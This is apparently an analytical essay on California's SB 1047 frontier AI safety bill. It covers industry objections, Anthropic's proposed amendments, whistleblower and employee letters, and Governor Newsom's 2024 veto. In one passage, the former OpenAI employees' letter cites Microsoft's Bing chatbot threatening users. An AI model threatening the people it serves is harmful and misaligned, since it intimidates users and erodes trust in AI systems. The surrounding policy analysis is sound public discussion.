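Besides objecting to particular clauses, opponents made four broader arguments: safety work was already being done, regulation belonged at the federal level, the science was too young, and existing law was enough.

### "The work is already being done"

This argument relies most on voluntary commitments. It had some substance, because companies had their own frameworks and OpenAI and Anthropic had just made testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute. A company that already followed a good framework would have gained little safety from an annual audit and would have taken on legal risk.

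Opponents who cited the White House commitments did not show that those commitments matched the bill's requirements, which went further on audits, incident reports and the release of dangerous models. The California Chamber said only that "many" of its members had signed.

There was also some evidence that companies did not always follow their own rules. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who supported the bill, alleged to CalMatters, in the article that The Markup carried, that in 2022 Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India an early version of an OpenAI model without the approval that OpenAI's procedures required. This is one former employee's account, and the alleged incident predates the White House commitments. It does illustrate two questions that opponents left unanswered in their letters, which were who would notice if a company broke its own rules and what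 would happen next.

The commitments were also a poor argument against legislation because the July 2023 signatories had made them only until regulation took over. OpenAI could reply that this meant federal regulation, which is roughly what Kwon argued, but then the case against the bill depends on the claim that the federal government should act instead.

### "Washington is the right level"

This was probably the opponents' best argument in principle. A mass-casualty weapon is a national problem, and much of the relevant expertise is in federal agencies. A company that sells one model nationwide would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. Lofgren and Eshoo had some credibility on this point because they had fought to protect California's privacy and clean-air laws from Congress. They thought frontier AI was an exceptional case in which a state should leave regulation to the federal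 government.

These opponents asked California to hold back as a matter of policy, expecting Congress to act. None of them claimed federal preemption, the doctrine by which federal law overrides state law, and no federal statute on frontier AI safety existed.

The opponents' letters gave little reason to expect lasting federal safety rules. Kwon referred to "a series of bills to regulate frontier AI models", but the three he named would have backed the AI Safety Institute, widened access to AI research resources and funded AI education. As he described them, none would have required a developer to test a model or hold it back. The executive order was binding, but the Republican Party had promised in July to repeal it. Wiener told start-up founders that he had no confidence in Washington to act. The California Chamber replied that California could still legislate in 2025 whoever won the election.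 That was true, but in saying so the Chamber conceded that a state law might be needed.

The duplication claim was weaker. SB 1047 would only have told developers to consider federal guidance, so overlap was likely but conflict was less likely. The executive order's reporting requirements did overlap with the bill's disclosures, but no federal rule imposed the bill's audit requirement, whistleblower protections or duty to hold back a dangerous model.

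### "The science is too young"

Lofgren, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, SIIA and CTA all made versions of this argument. It was strong against the June version of the bill, which demanded "reasonable assurance", because nobody had a test that could show what a model would never do, especially after other people had retrained it. Ramaswamy added that auditors would face the same problem because they had no standard measures to audit against.

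The August change to a reasonable care standard answered much of this objection. The California Chamber still asked Newsom whether it could ever be reasonable to proceed when a developer could not "totally eliminate" the possibility of critical harm. It could, because reasonable care requires developers to prevent unreasonable risk, not all risk. But courts would have struggled to decide which risks were unreasonable in the early cases, as they do with any new technology, and developers had reason to dislike being the defendants in those cases.

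The argument that the science is too young also undermines the claim that companies are already doing the work. If nobody can measure whether a model is dangerous, the tests that companies had promised to run could do little to reassure the public. SIIA and CTA made both points within a few paragraphs. They told Newsom that no standards existed to measure the risks of misuse, then presented the companies' work with the AI Safety Institute as the sensible way to make frontier models safe.

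Meta had promised the White House that it would red-team its models, and had promised in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk. A month after the Seoul pledge, it told Wiener that no benchmarks existed for the safety testing the bill envisioned. Opponents also disagreed about the state of federal guidance. Lofgren wrote on 7 August that the NIST guidance on which the bill relied did not yet exist. Two weeks later, the California Chamber presented NIST's July draft as proof that the federal government was acting.

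The two arguments can be reconciled. Companies might reasonably promise to look for dangers without being able to prove that there are none, and while methods are changing fast it helps to be able to revise a test without consulting a lawyer. SIIA and CTA seem to have had something like this in mind when they called the Institute's work a sensible approach for a field whose metrics were "in their infancy". This is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but SB 1047 left each developer to write its own protocol and choose its own tests. Some of its duties, including publishing a safety plan, reporting a stolen model and not retaliating against whistleblowers, required no measurement science. Lofgren and Eshoo supported the whistleblower rules and praised the new public reporting requirements, so their objection about the science did not extend to the whole bill.

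The California Chamber's argument is harder to defend. Its coalition told Newsom that the threats "in no way appear to be imminent" and that the technology to be regulated did not yet exist, but in the same letter it cited its members' support for commitments to test for those threats. A legislature can prepare for a remote danger just as companies can.

### "Existing law is enough"

Ramaswamy was right that using a model to build a biological weapon was already a crime. But criminal law punishes the attacker, usually after the attack, and does not require the developer to take precautions. There might also be no human attacker to prosecute for one of the bill's critical harms, in which a model causes mass casualties while acting with little human oversight.

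Opponents faced a dilemma over civil liability. If negligence law already made careless developers pay for the harm they enabled, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis suggested, the bill's reasonable-care standard was less radical than they claimed. If it did not, existing law was not enough. Ramaswamy took the second position to show that the bill created new liability, writing that developer liability under existing tort law was "limited" because software contracts tend to block negligence claims for purely economic loss. That rule would not stop a bystander from suing over a physical injury, so he probably understated existing liability.

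He could have held both positions consistently by arguing that developers should not be liable for what other people do with their models. The California Chamber's coalition took this view from the start, writing in March that liability should rest with the user who intended harm. By August it was comparing the bill to a law that made engine manufacturers automatically liable for any dangerous car someone else built with their engines. The comparison was inaccurate for the final text, which would have given a defence to developers who had taken reasonable care. The underlying disagreement was whether someone who releases a powerful tool owes the public any care against foreseeable misuse by others. The White House signatories had already accepted some responsibility of that kind when they agreed to test their models for help with weapons and cyberattacks.

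## Why did supporters cite the same company frameworks in the bill's favour?

Supporters of SB 1047 saw the companies' promises as an admission that developers owed the public some care, and they wanted those promises to be enforceable. Senator Wiener made this point to nearly every critic he answered. Anthropic, which had published the first company framework, drew a more complicated lesson from its own experience and persuaded Wiener to change the bill.

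### Wiener's argument

On 1 July 2024 Wiener wrote to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz that the large developers had already publicly committed to the safety testing in his bill. He wanted the testing required by law because voluntary commitments can change when companies get new leaders or face new competitors. In August he told Lofgren that the public should not have to depend on unenforceable promises. Later that month he replied to OpenAI that the bill asked large labs to "do what they've already committed to doing" (PYMNTS, *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*).

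In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had also pointed to the procedures that developers "already claim to implement". This wording was more careful than Wiener's, since no outsider could check what the companies did. The committee said that testing powerful models, and blocking them only in extreme cases, was the "bare minimum" Californians should expect from an industry that claimed to have their interests at heart.

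The argument creates a dilemma for any company that cited its promises against the bill. A law requiring the same conduct adds little burden if the company keeps its promises, and the public needs the law if it doesn't. A company can't easily answer that it keeps its promises but finds them too burdensome as law, because it then has to explain the extra burden.

The dilemma does not apply to Andreessen Horowitz, which had made no promises, or to the duties that went beyond the companies' promises, such as annual audits and checks on cloud customers.

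This argument worked best against OpenAI. Jason Kwon had presented the White House commitments as part of an adequate federal effort, so OpenAI could hardly object to the testing itself. Wiener pointed out that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter but doubted it would. He added that, by OpenAI's reasoning, California would never have passed its data privacy law.

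Wiener answered the other objections with mixed success. When opponents warned that developers would leave the state, he replied that the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, wherever they were based. This was a good answer because few large developers would give up the California market to avoid a safety plan. He answered Lofgren's complaint that the bill neglected present harms by listing other bills then before the legislature on deepfakes, discrimination and watermarking. His reply to her point about missing standards was weaker. He cited NIST's draft guidance and the Seoul commitments as evidence that standards existed, but in Seoul the companies had only promised to set thresholds by the following February.

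He also understated the Attorney General's powers under his own bill. He told the two investment firms that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer had neglected its testing or precautions and a catastrophe had then occurred. According to the committee's summary two weeks earlier, the Attorney General could also act on an imminent threat, and could seek penalties even without a catastrophe or an imminent threat.

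### Why a kept promise can still be costly to turn into law

One reason a careful company had to prefer a voluntary framework to a statute was that it could revise the framework itself. Anthropic's board could change the company's framework, but only the legislature can rewrite a statute. If a test turns out to measure the wrong thing, a company legally required to keep running it wastes effort it could spend on a better test.

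SB 1047 dealt with much of this problem by letting each developer write and amend its own protocol. The bill itself set the rules that would have been harder to change, including the audits, the reporting deadline and the subjects a protocol had to cover. But Wiener worried about this freedom to revise. A company can use it to replace a bad test or to drop a good one that has become inconvenient, and outsiders may struggle to tell which has happened.

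Liability also costs money even when a company does everything right. The company has to keep records with a future lawsuit in mind, pay auditors and have lawyers read documents that engineers used to write for each other. After a catastrophe, a test that looked sensible beforehand may look negligent to a court that knows the outcome. The California Chamber of Commerce went further and told Newsom that the bill imposed "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability". That was not true of the final text, which would have given developers a defence if they had taken reasonable care, but mounting that defence would still have been expensive.

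One objection is that the bill might have bound companies more tightly the more they promised. If one developer wrote forty precise rules and another wrote five vague ones, an auditor, a disgruntled employee or the Attorney General could find a breach of the first protocol much more easily. The first developer's lawyers would then advise it to write less next time, so the law would have weakened the best frameworks.

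SB 1047 had some protection against vague protocols. It required protocols to be objective and detailed enough for outsiders to check, let courts compare a developer's protocol with those of its rivals, and imposed a duty of reasonable care whatever the protocol contained. A vague protocol would therefore have carried legal risk. How well this would have worked depends on how willing courts and auditors would have been to call a protocol too vague, which nobody can know because the law never took effect.

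A developer with a strong framework might also want the law because a binding rule could impose similar costs on careless competitors. Anthropic gave a version of this argument.

### Anthropic's July letter

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, opposing the bill as it stood but offering to support it if legislators made a long list of changes. The company said that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks and that regulation should supply them. It did not use its framework to argue that regulation was unnecessary.

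Anthropic compared the bill's safety and security protocols to its own Responsible Scaling Policy, the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks, and a policy from Magic, a smaller AI developer. Anthropic had applied its policy to two major product launches and found it effective and "a reasonable burden" for any company that could afford to train a covered model. This was useful evidence for Wiener against opponents who called such requirements unworkable, because Anthropic had already worked under similar ones. However, Anthropic was judging its own policy, and had only two launches to go on.

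Anthropic also concluded from the same experience that California should require developers to have a plan but should not decide what went into it. Its leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting the company's policy, yet the first launch under it exposed many ambiguities. The company described such policies as "wet clay" and saw a substantial risk that the state would be wrong about which measures prevent catastrophes.

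These conclusions are compatible. A company can know that it is feasible to run tests, set thresholds and publish the results without knowing whether it has chosen the right tests. The difficulty is that a law requiring a plan of any quality would be satisfied by a bad plan. Anthropic's answer was to replace most pre-harm enforcement, meaning legal action by the state before anyone is hurt, with liability afterwards. Its proposal had three parts:

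1. Developers of models costing more than $100 million to train would have to write and publish a safety plan, with the contents left to them.
2. Before any harm, the state could act if a company had no plan, failed to implement it or lied about it, or if a catastrophe was imminent.
3. If a catastrophe happened and a plan that fell short of best practice had materially contributed to it, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

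Anthropic defended the third part by comparing AI models with laptops, which answers the California Chamber's comparison to engine manufacturers. Courts rightly do not blame a laptop's maker when a terrorist uses the laptop to plan an attack, because the maker had no realistic way to prevent it. But a developer can train an AI model to refuse to help, so Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

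The proposal has a serious weakness because liability deters a company only up to what the company can pay. A developer worth $10 billion has good reason to avoid causing $1 billion of damage, but it would be bankrupt whether its model contributed to $50 billion of damage or $200 billion. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes, which were the ones the bill was about. Compulsory insurance could help, and so could penalties for careless conduct that happened to cause no harm, but Anthropic did not propose the insurance in July and was asking legislators to cut back the penalties.

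Anthropic also expected its approach to appeal to people who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe, since they could decline to guard against one "at their own peril". But if a sceptical developer turned out to be wrong, most of the victims would be people who had no say in its safety plan, and compensation could not help those who died.

### What Anthropic got

Wiener said the August amendments did not reflect "100%" of Anthropic's requests but that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments", according to ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle*. The table compares the main requests with the bill that reached Newsom.

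| Anthropic's request in July | Met? | The final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes | The Government Operations Agency took over some of its powers |
| Count the quality of a developer's plan when judging reasonable care | Yes | One of several considerations for a court |
| Remove criminal penalties for perjury | Yes | Civil penalties only |
| Publish a redacted plan instead of filing it with the state | Yes | The Attorney General could still ask for the full text |
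| Make clear that developers may test a model before they have assessed it | Yes | An exemption for "reasonable evaluation" |
| Restrict pre-harm enforcement to missing, ignored or misrepresented plans and imminent catastrophes | Partly | Large penalties required harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions did not |
| Leave the plan's contents to the company | Partly | Developers chose their tests, within requirements set by the bill |
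| Count a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever was greater | Partly | The $10 million figure, without the 10% test |
| Remove the checks on cloud customers | No | Kept |
| Protect only whistleblowers who report false statements or breaches of the plan, and exclude contractors | No | Wider protection, including for contractors |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | No | 72 hours |
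| Remove the open-ended category of critical harm | No | Kept |

Overall, the changes moved the bill towards reasonable care and away from a specialist regulator, which was close to what Anthropic had proposed. But Anthropic was not solely responsible for the changes that matched its requests. Wiener said he was also responding to "many others in the industry", and Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had attacked the perjury clause before Anthropic did.

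### Anthropic's August letter

Anthropic (2024) wrote again on 21 August, this time to Newsom, in a letter signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company called the new bill roughly halfway between its own proposed version and the original. It thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs but said it was not certain. In July it had guaranteed its support only if legislators made every change it requested, and it never quite endorsed the bill or asked Newsom to sign it. It did not oppose the bill either, though Silicon Republic listed it among the opponents the next day.

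By August, Anthropic was putting more weight on the failings of voluntary frameworks. Some companies still had none, others had been vague, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its plan or test results. Anthropic thought that requiring every developer to have a plan and be honest about it would be a major improvement with very little downside. But it conceded that publication alone might lead companies to "declare very weak safety and security practices", with only public disapproval to fear. A state that enforces only what each company chooses to write down can't correct this, so Anthropic wanted liability or some other hard incentive, and mentioned regulation through insurance as one option.

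OpenAI had written to Wiener on the same day, and Anthropic shared one of its premises, accepting that risks to national security might in theory be best handled federally. But Anthropic feared that Congress would not act in time, because models might be open to serious misuse in one to three years. It suggested that California could build on the non-binding guidance it expected from the federal AI Safety Institute, whereas OpenAI cited federal work as a reason for the state to stay out.

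Anthropic was still concerned that pre-harm enforcement might return. The Attorney General could still seek an injunction over any part of the bill before harm occurred. The Government Operations Agency's guidance on safety plans would not be binding, but the agency could set binding requirements for auditors, who would have to check compliance with the whole bill, including its duty of reasonable care. Anthropic worried that the agency might therefore influence developers' plans through their auditors. Its best reading of the bill was that this would not happen, but it found the wording ambiguous.

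It asked the state to interpret the bill narrowly and to keep to catastrophic risk. It also blamed the bill's supporters for some of the opposition, because they had realised "very late in the process" how much provisions unrelated to safety would hurt their cause. Wiener's early drafts partly support this criticism. Their rules on uniform prices for computing power and AI models, which Anthropic had asked him to remove, had little to do with preventing a catastrophe.

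### Did the amendments weaken the bill?

Some critics thought Anthropic had done more harm than good. Bruna de Castro e Silva, an AI governance specialist at Saidot, told ITPro that companies like Anthropic had played a significant role in "watering down" the rules. She argued that the original bill would have made sure systems were safe before release, while the new one dealt with safety only after damage had occurred. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog reported that Anthropic's changes had loosened legal liability, but thought the bill's framework was still intact.

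The bill would still have required developers to test models before release and hold back those that posed an unreasonable risk, so the charge that it had become purely reactive was wrong. Some press reports probably encouraged the mistake. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*, for instance, said the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. In fact, the state could have asked a court to make a developer fix such practices, and Anthropic complained about this power a week later.

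The critics had a better point about penalties. An injunction makes a company obey from the date of the order but does not punish it for earlier violations. A developer that skipped its tests and released a model that happened to cause no harm would have faced no percentage-based fine. It could reasonably have waited to comply until the Attorney General noticed, and without the Frontier Model Division the state would have had fewer specialists to detect violations. Auditors would have made up for some of this.

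But the earlier version would have let officials seek large penalties under a standard nobody knew how to meet. A developer fined in 2026 for lacking "reasonable assurance" could have argued, with some justification, that no other developer had it either. The best compromise was probably to penalise clear breaches, such as having no plan or lying about it, without waiting for harm, and to keep the looser standard for everything else. Anthropic's July proposal came close to this because it would have let the state act early in those cases. The final text was more lenient than that proposal, reserving the large penalties for harm or an imminent threat even when a company had failed to write a plan.

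### The letters from laboratory employees

The day after OpenAI's letter, two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote to Newsom and the leaders of the legislature. In their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), they said they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely and honestly. They wrote that OpenAI had "already largely agreed" to the bill's requirements at the White House and in Seoul, so its opposition raised questions about how firm those commitments were. The main difference, in their view, was that the bill would make companies show the public that they were keeping their word and hold them accountable if they were not.

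They also argued that OpenAI's past assurances had been unreliable. The company had demanded that they give up the right to criticise it or risk losing millions of dollars in equity, and it had advertised strict security controls despite a major breach. They repeated Kokotajlo's allegation about the release of GPT-4 in India and cited threats made to users by Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology. These last two episodes came before the White House commitments, so they are evidence of how seriously OpenAI took its own procedures, not that it broke a promise to the government. They acknowledged that none of the incidents had been catastrophic, but attributed this to the weakness of the models rather than the companies' precautions.

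Saunders and Kokotajlo also answered the argument for federal regulation by saying that Congress could override California's law if it passed its own. They praised Anthropic for asking for specific changes and then weighing the result, but they disagreed with some of its requests, which they did not name. One likely candidate is the request to narrow the whistleblower rules, because they thought employees would be the first to know if a developer was doing something seriously unsafe.

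Under the wording Anthropic requested, the bill would have given no new protection to an engineer who went to the Attorney General believing a model was dangerous, if the company had fully followed its safety plan and described it truthfully. The final text would have protected that engineer if they had reasonable cause to think the risk of critical harm was unreasonable. Anthropic feared that broad protection would encourage spurious complaints and leaks of trade secrets, and some would surely have followed. But outsiders most need to hear from employees when a safety plan is bad, and Anthropic wanted to leave the content of those plans to the companies.

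Academics who supported the bill also presented it as modest. In August the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig told the state's leaders that the bill was the "bare minimum for effective regulation" (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*).

On 9 September, with the bill on Newsom's desk, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta issued a statement supporting it, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm and to put reasonable safeguards in place. The signatories included Hinton, formerly of Google; Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's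 research on controlling highly capable AI; and Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 names, including the Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, and repeated the San Francisco Standard's finding that 37 signatories worked for companies opposing the bill.

Those 37 were a small share of their companies' staff and not a random sample of it. Their view is still some evidence about feasibility, because they were publicly disagreeing with their own employers.

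## Did Newsom's veto rest on voluntary commitments?

Judging by the reasons he gave, Newsom's veto did not rest on voluntary commitments. His veto message of 29 September 2024 did not mention any company's safety framework or voluntary commitment, or claim that developers were already doing enough (Newsom, 2024). He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", which is closer to Senator Wiener's position than to OpenAI's. But after the veto, almost the only safeguards aimed at the harms in the bill were the companies' promises and the federal order that made them report their tests.

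### The reasons in the veto message

Newsom gave four main reasons for rejecting SB 1047:

1. The bill used training cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate, when the state might do better to evaluate a system's actual risks.
2. It left out smaller, specialised models, which could turn out to be just as dangerous, so it might give the public "a false sense of security".
3. It took no account of whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. It therefore applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system.
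4. It lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He did not define this, but he seems to have meant measuring what models can do and projecting where that is heading.

Newsom also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California and worried about curtailing innovation, though he wrote only a few lines about the economy. He did not mention start-ups, open-source models, audits or legal liability, which took up much of the opponents' letters.

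Newsom pointed to three examples of work he considered better grounded: guidance on national security risks that the U.S. AI Safety Institute was still writing, risk analyses that state agencies were doing under his September 2023 executive order, and more than a dozen AI bills he had signed in the previous 30 days.

Newsom cited the Institute's voluntary guidance as an example of work "rooted in science and fact", not as a reason to do without a law. He did not mention the Institute's month-old agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which were the best example he had of companies cooperating voluntarily.

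The risk analyses put duties on state officials, not on developers. According to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), the state's Office of Emergency Services was already working with frontier model companies to study threats to energy infrastructure. SB 896, which Newsom signed on the day of the veto, required the office to analyse AI threats to critical infrastructure, including those that could lead to mass casualties. He told the office to study water systems next, then communications.

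The Governor's Office counted 17 newly signed AI bills but listed 18. About half dealt with deepfakes and other fabricated content. Some regulated developers, for example by requiring them to publish information about their training data. None of the 18 required developers to test whether a model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack, or to withhold a dangerous model.

### How far he agreed with the opponents

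Newsom's demand for evidence resembles an argument that Representative Zoe Lofgren had been making since early August. Lofgren had told Wiener that she supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used the same phrase to describe the Institute's guidance. Judging by the wording, whoever drafted his message had probably read her letter or something that borrowed from it, but this does not show that she changed his mind.

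Newsom's complaint about use resembles one in a 28 August letter from NetChoice and allied trade groups, which objected that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". However, the groups wanted the state to punish people who misuse AI, while Newsom was concerned with the settings in which organisations deploy it. Acting on his concern would mean new rules for ordinary businesses.

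Newsom's plan for the following year also matched a suggestion in the letter that the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition sent him on 6 September to request a veto. The letter cited the White House commitments, so his office had received the argument about voluntary commitments three weeks before the veto, but he did not use it.

Newsom openly rejected another of the opponents' main arguments, that regulation should be left to the federal government. OpenAI wanted federal regulation of frontier models, and Lofgren and Eshoo had asked the state to defer to Congress. Newsom wrote that he disagreed with anyone who thought California had no role in regulating AI's implications for national security, and that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe. These statements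 would have made it hard for him to veto a later bill on the ground that frontier AI was a federal matter.

Some of the bill's opponents read more agreement into the veto than Newsom's message contained. Lofgren praised the veto and repeated that the federal government should handle the issue, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). The investor Marc Andreessen thanked Newsom for choosing "freedom to compute, over safetyism, doomerism, and decline", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024).

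The newsletter article *A victory for innovation and open source* contrasted the bill, which Newsom thought lacked empirical analysis, with the federal government's evidence-based work. The contrast is weak because SB 1047 would have required developers to consider the same federal guidance, and the Institute's July draft recommended much of what the bill would have required. If the guidance rested on good evidence, a large part of the bill did too.

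### Do the reasons hold up?

Regulating how AI is used works well when the danger comes from where a system is deployed. If a hospital lets a model choose drug doses, the state can sensibly regulate the hospital, however small the model is. This approach works badly against deliberate misuse. Someone who wants help making a pathogen will not register as a high-risk user, and their conversation with the model may look much like a student's. Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter of the bill who blogs as thezvi, argued that a developer who releases a model's weights has no control over what people do with it. The developer therefore has to take precautions before release, when the bill's main duties would have applied.

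Lofgren and Eshoo preferred to stop such an attacker with federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons. These controls would help no matter which model the attacker used. They are a good idea, but they don't regulate uses of AI and would do nothing against a cyberattack.

Newsom's remark about "basic functions" was misleading. The bill put its safety duties on the developer of a covered model, not on a business that used the model to answer customers' questions. A company that trained a covered model only for a harmless internal task would still have faced the full set of duties. But a general-purpose model that handles billing questions for one customer can handle chemistry questions for another, so one can infer little about its dangerous uses from its harmless ones.

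Rules about how AI is used can also be harder on small businesses. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had criticised SB 1047, warned against such rules after the veto, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. He pointed out that one of Newsom's executive orders had already led to a requirement that anyone seeking a state contract document all their uses of generative AI.

Newsom had a better point about small models. Developers can train a small model to imitate a larger one, so dangerous abilities could spread to models well below the bill's threshold. The bill set a fixed minimum cost for covered models, so including cheaper ones would have taken a new law. But that gap is a reason to add a rule for small models, not to drop the rule for large ones. It justifies a veto only if a partial law is worse than none, perhaps because the public would stop worrying once it passed. Newsom offered no evidence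 for that.

Covering small models would also have burdened the start-ups that most opponents wanted to protect. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, thanked Newsom after the veto for enabling "small entrepreneurs and academia – not big tech – to dominate", although he had just faulted the bill for leaving small models out. The journalist Kelsey Piper asked whether a single person in California believed that criticism was his real reason for the veto. Mowshowitz, who quotes both, is surely right that a broader bill would have been even more likely to be vetoed.

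The choice between regulating by size and regulating by "actual risks" was also less sharp than Newsom suggested. Nobody knows a model's risks until someone tests it, so a law has to decide which developers must run the tests. SB 1047 used size to identify those developers, then made release depend on the risk that remained.

Wiener responded to the criticism that the bill lacked evidence by saying that leading AI experts had helped write it and that any suggestion it had no empirical basis was "patently absurd" (Senator Scott Wiener's office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). But expert authorship is not evidence, and in 2024 there was little public evidence that AI models could help cause mass casualties. Wiener gave a better answer when he told KQED that people were already trying to cause the harms the bill addressed. Nobody knew how much a model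 would help them, however. SB 1047 would have produced some of the missing evidence by requiring test records, published audits and incident reports.

Wiener also complained that Newsom contradicted himself by saying the bill went both too far and not far enough. The two criticisms are compatible, since a law can burden harmless large systems while missing dangerous small ones. The veto message is harder to reconcile with Newsom's earlier public statements.

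### Other explanations for the veto

On 17 September, twelve days before the veto, Newsom discussed the bill on stage with Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff at the company's Dreamforce conference. He worried about a "chilling effect" on AI development and said, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that" (Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024)). He said he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which hypothetical, and called some of the other AI bills on his desk "more surgical". He also told the audience that California had to lead on regulation because the federal government was not acting (ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*).

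In these reported remarks Newsom did not mention the companies' voluntary commitments or complain that the bill ignored small models. Wiener said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill. Newsom could have offered them, since he said he had proposed several amendments to a driverless-truck bill that he vetoed the same weekend. Competitiveness therefore probably mattered more to him than the bill's omission of small models.

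It is unclear how much the bill would have harmed the industry. Mowshowitz argued that investors expected little harm. On 17 September, the odds of Newsom signing the bill fell from 46% to 20% on the betting site Polymarket, yet the share prices of Nvidia and the large technology companies barely moved. But if the bill would have cut Nvidia's value by 1%, a 26-point drop in its chances should have raised the shares by only about a quarter of 1%, too little to distinguish from normal daily trading. Large companies' share prices also don't show how the bill would have affected start-ups.

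Pelosi's opposition is another possible explanation for the veto. In August she had called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" (Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024)). Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) described her as close to Newsom and reported that many people saw her intervention as an attempt to undercut Wiener, who was expected to compete with her daughter for her seat in Congress. That motive might explain her opposition, but it does not show why Newsom vetoed the bill. Eight other California Democrats in Congress had also written to him with policy objections.

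Lobbying records are limited evidence that industry pressure led to the veto. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying California's legislature, governor's office and agencies in the first half of 2024. That figure covers dozens of policies besides SB 1047, and the period ended two months before the bill reached Newsom. Politico reported that the bill's opponents had also hired lobbying firms, some of whose principals had ties to Newsom.

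The Los Angeles Times found that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his recall. One was Ron Conway, an investor who opposed SB 1047 but had also supported Wiener in the past. Catie Stewart, a political consultant who used to work for Wiener, told Politico that angering technology donors is "a scary thing" for anyone considering a run for president, but she did not claim to know what Newsom was thinking.

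Newsom had already gone against the tech industry in 2024, when he signed a law restricting "addictive feeds" for children over the objections of Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, two trade groups that also opposed SB 1047. His spokesman, Bob Salladay, said the governor rejected "the friend-or-enemy framing about the tech industry". Public opinion is unlikely to explain the veto, because a poll by the AI Policy Institute, with questions Ball helped write, found 62% in favour of the bill and 25% against. Most voters were probably not paying much attention, so Newsom risked little by disappointing them.

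Newsom's own statements are the best evidence of his motives, and they point mainly to a fear of driving away an industry that California depends on. Nobody outside his office can tell whether lobbyists and donors gave him that fear or merely shared it. He had long been enthusiastic about technology, and in a 2013 book he called government's slowness to adopt it "a big problem". But he also told the Los Angeles Times in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* that SB 1047 was the kind of bill where the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was". If he meant that, access to him mattered a great deal.

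### Wiener's reply and the expert group

In his response to the veto, Wiener called the large laboratories' safety commitments "admirable" but said that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". Newsom had not relied on such commitments, so Wiener was answering the companies. He also said that, after the veto, companies building extremely powerful technology faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". This was a slight overstatement, since the reporting duty in Biden's executive order was still in force.

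Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more conciliatory. He said the core of the bill, requiring developers to write meaningful safety policies and having some way to check that they followed them, was a prerequisite for a thriving AI industry. He treated Newsom as sharing the aim of finding the right rules, and promised that Anthropic would help look for a consensus the following year.

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three academics would help the state develop "workable guardrails" for AI: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's institute for human-centred AI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. They were to produce the kind of analysis he said the bill lacked, a science-based study of frontier models' capabilities, risks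 and direction of development. His office mentioned no power to demand information from companies, so the group would have to work with whatever developers chose to disclose.

Li's appointment annoyed the bill's supporters. She had argued in Fortune that SB 1047 would harm American innovation, and her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million, as Brice (2024) reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*. Teri Olle, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, told Politico that it was "ironic" to put outspoken opponents in charge of writing safety guardrails. Li replied that it would be ironic to leave out the experts who were building AI, and that leaders of large technology companies had long had the most say in these discussions.

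Her financial conflict was probably small, since a single training run above the bill's $100 million threshold would have used up almost half of what World Labs had raised. Olle's worry that an opponent of the bill would steer the group towards weak recommendations was more serious. The California Governor's Office (2025) released the group's final report the following June, and when Newsom signed SB 53 that September, his office said the new law built on the report's recommendations.

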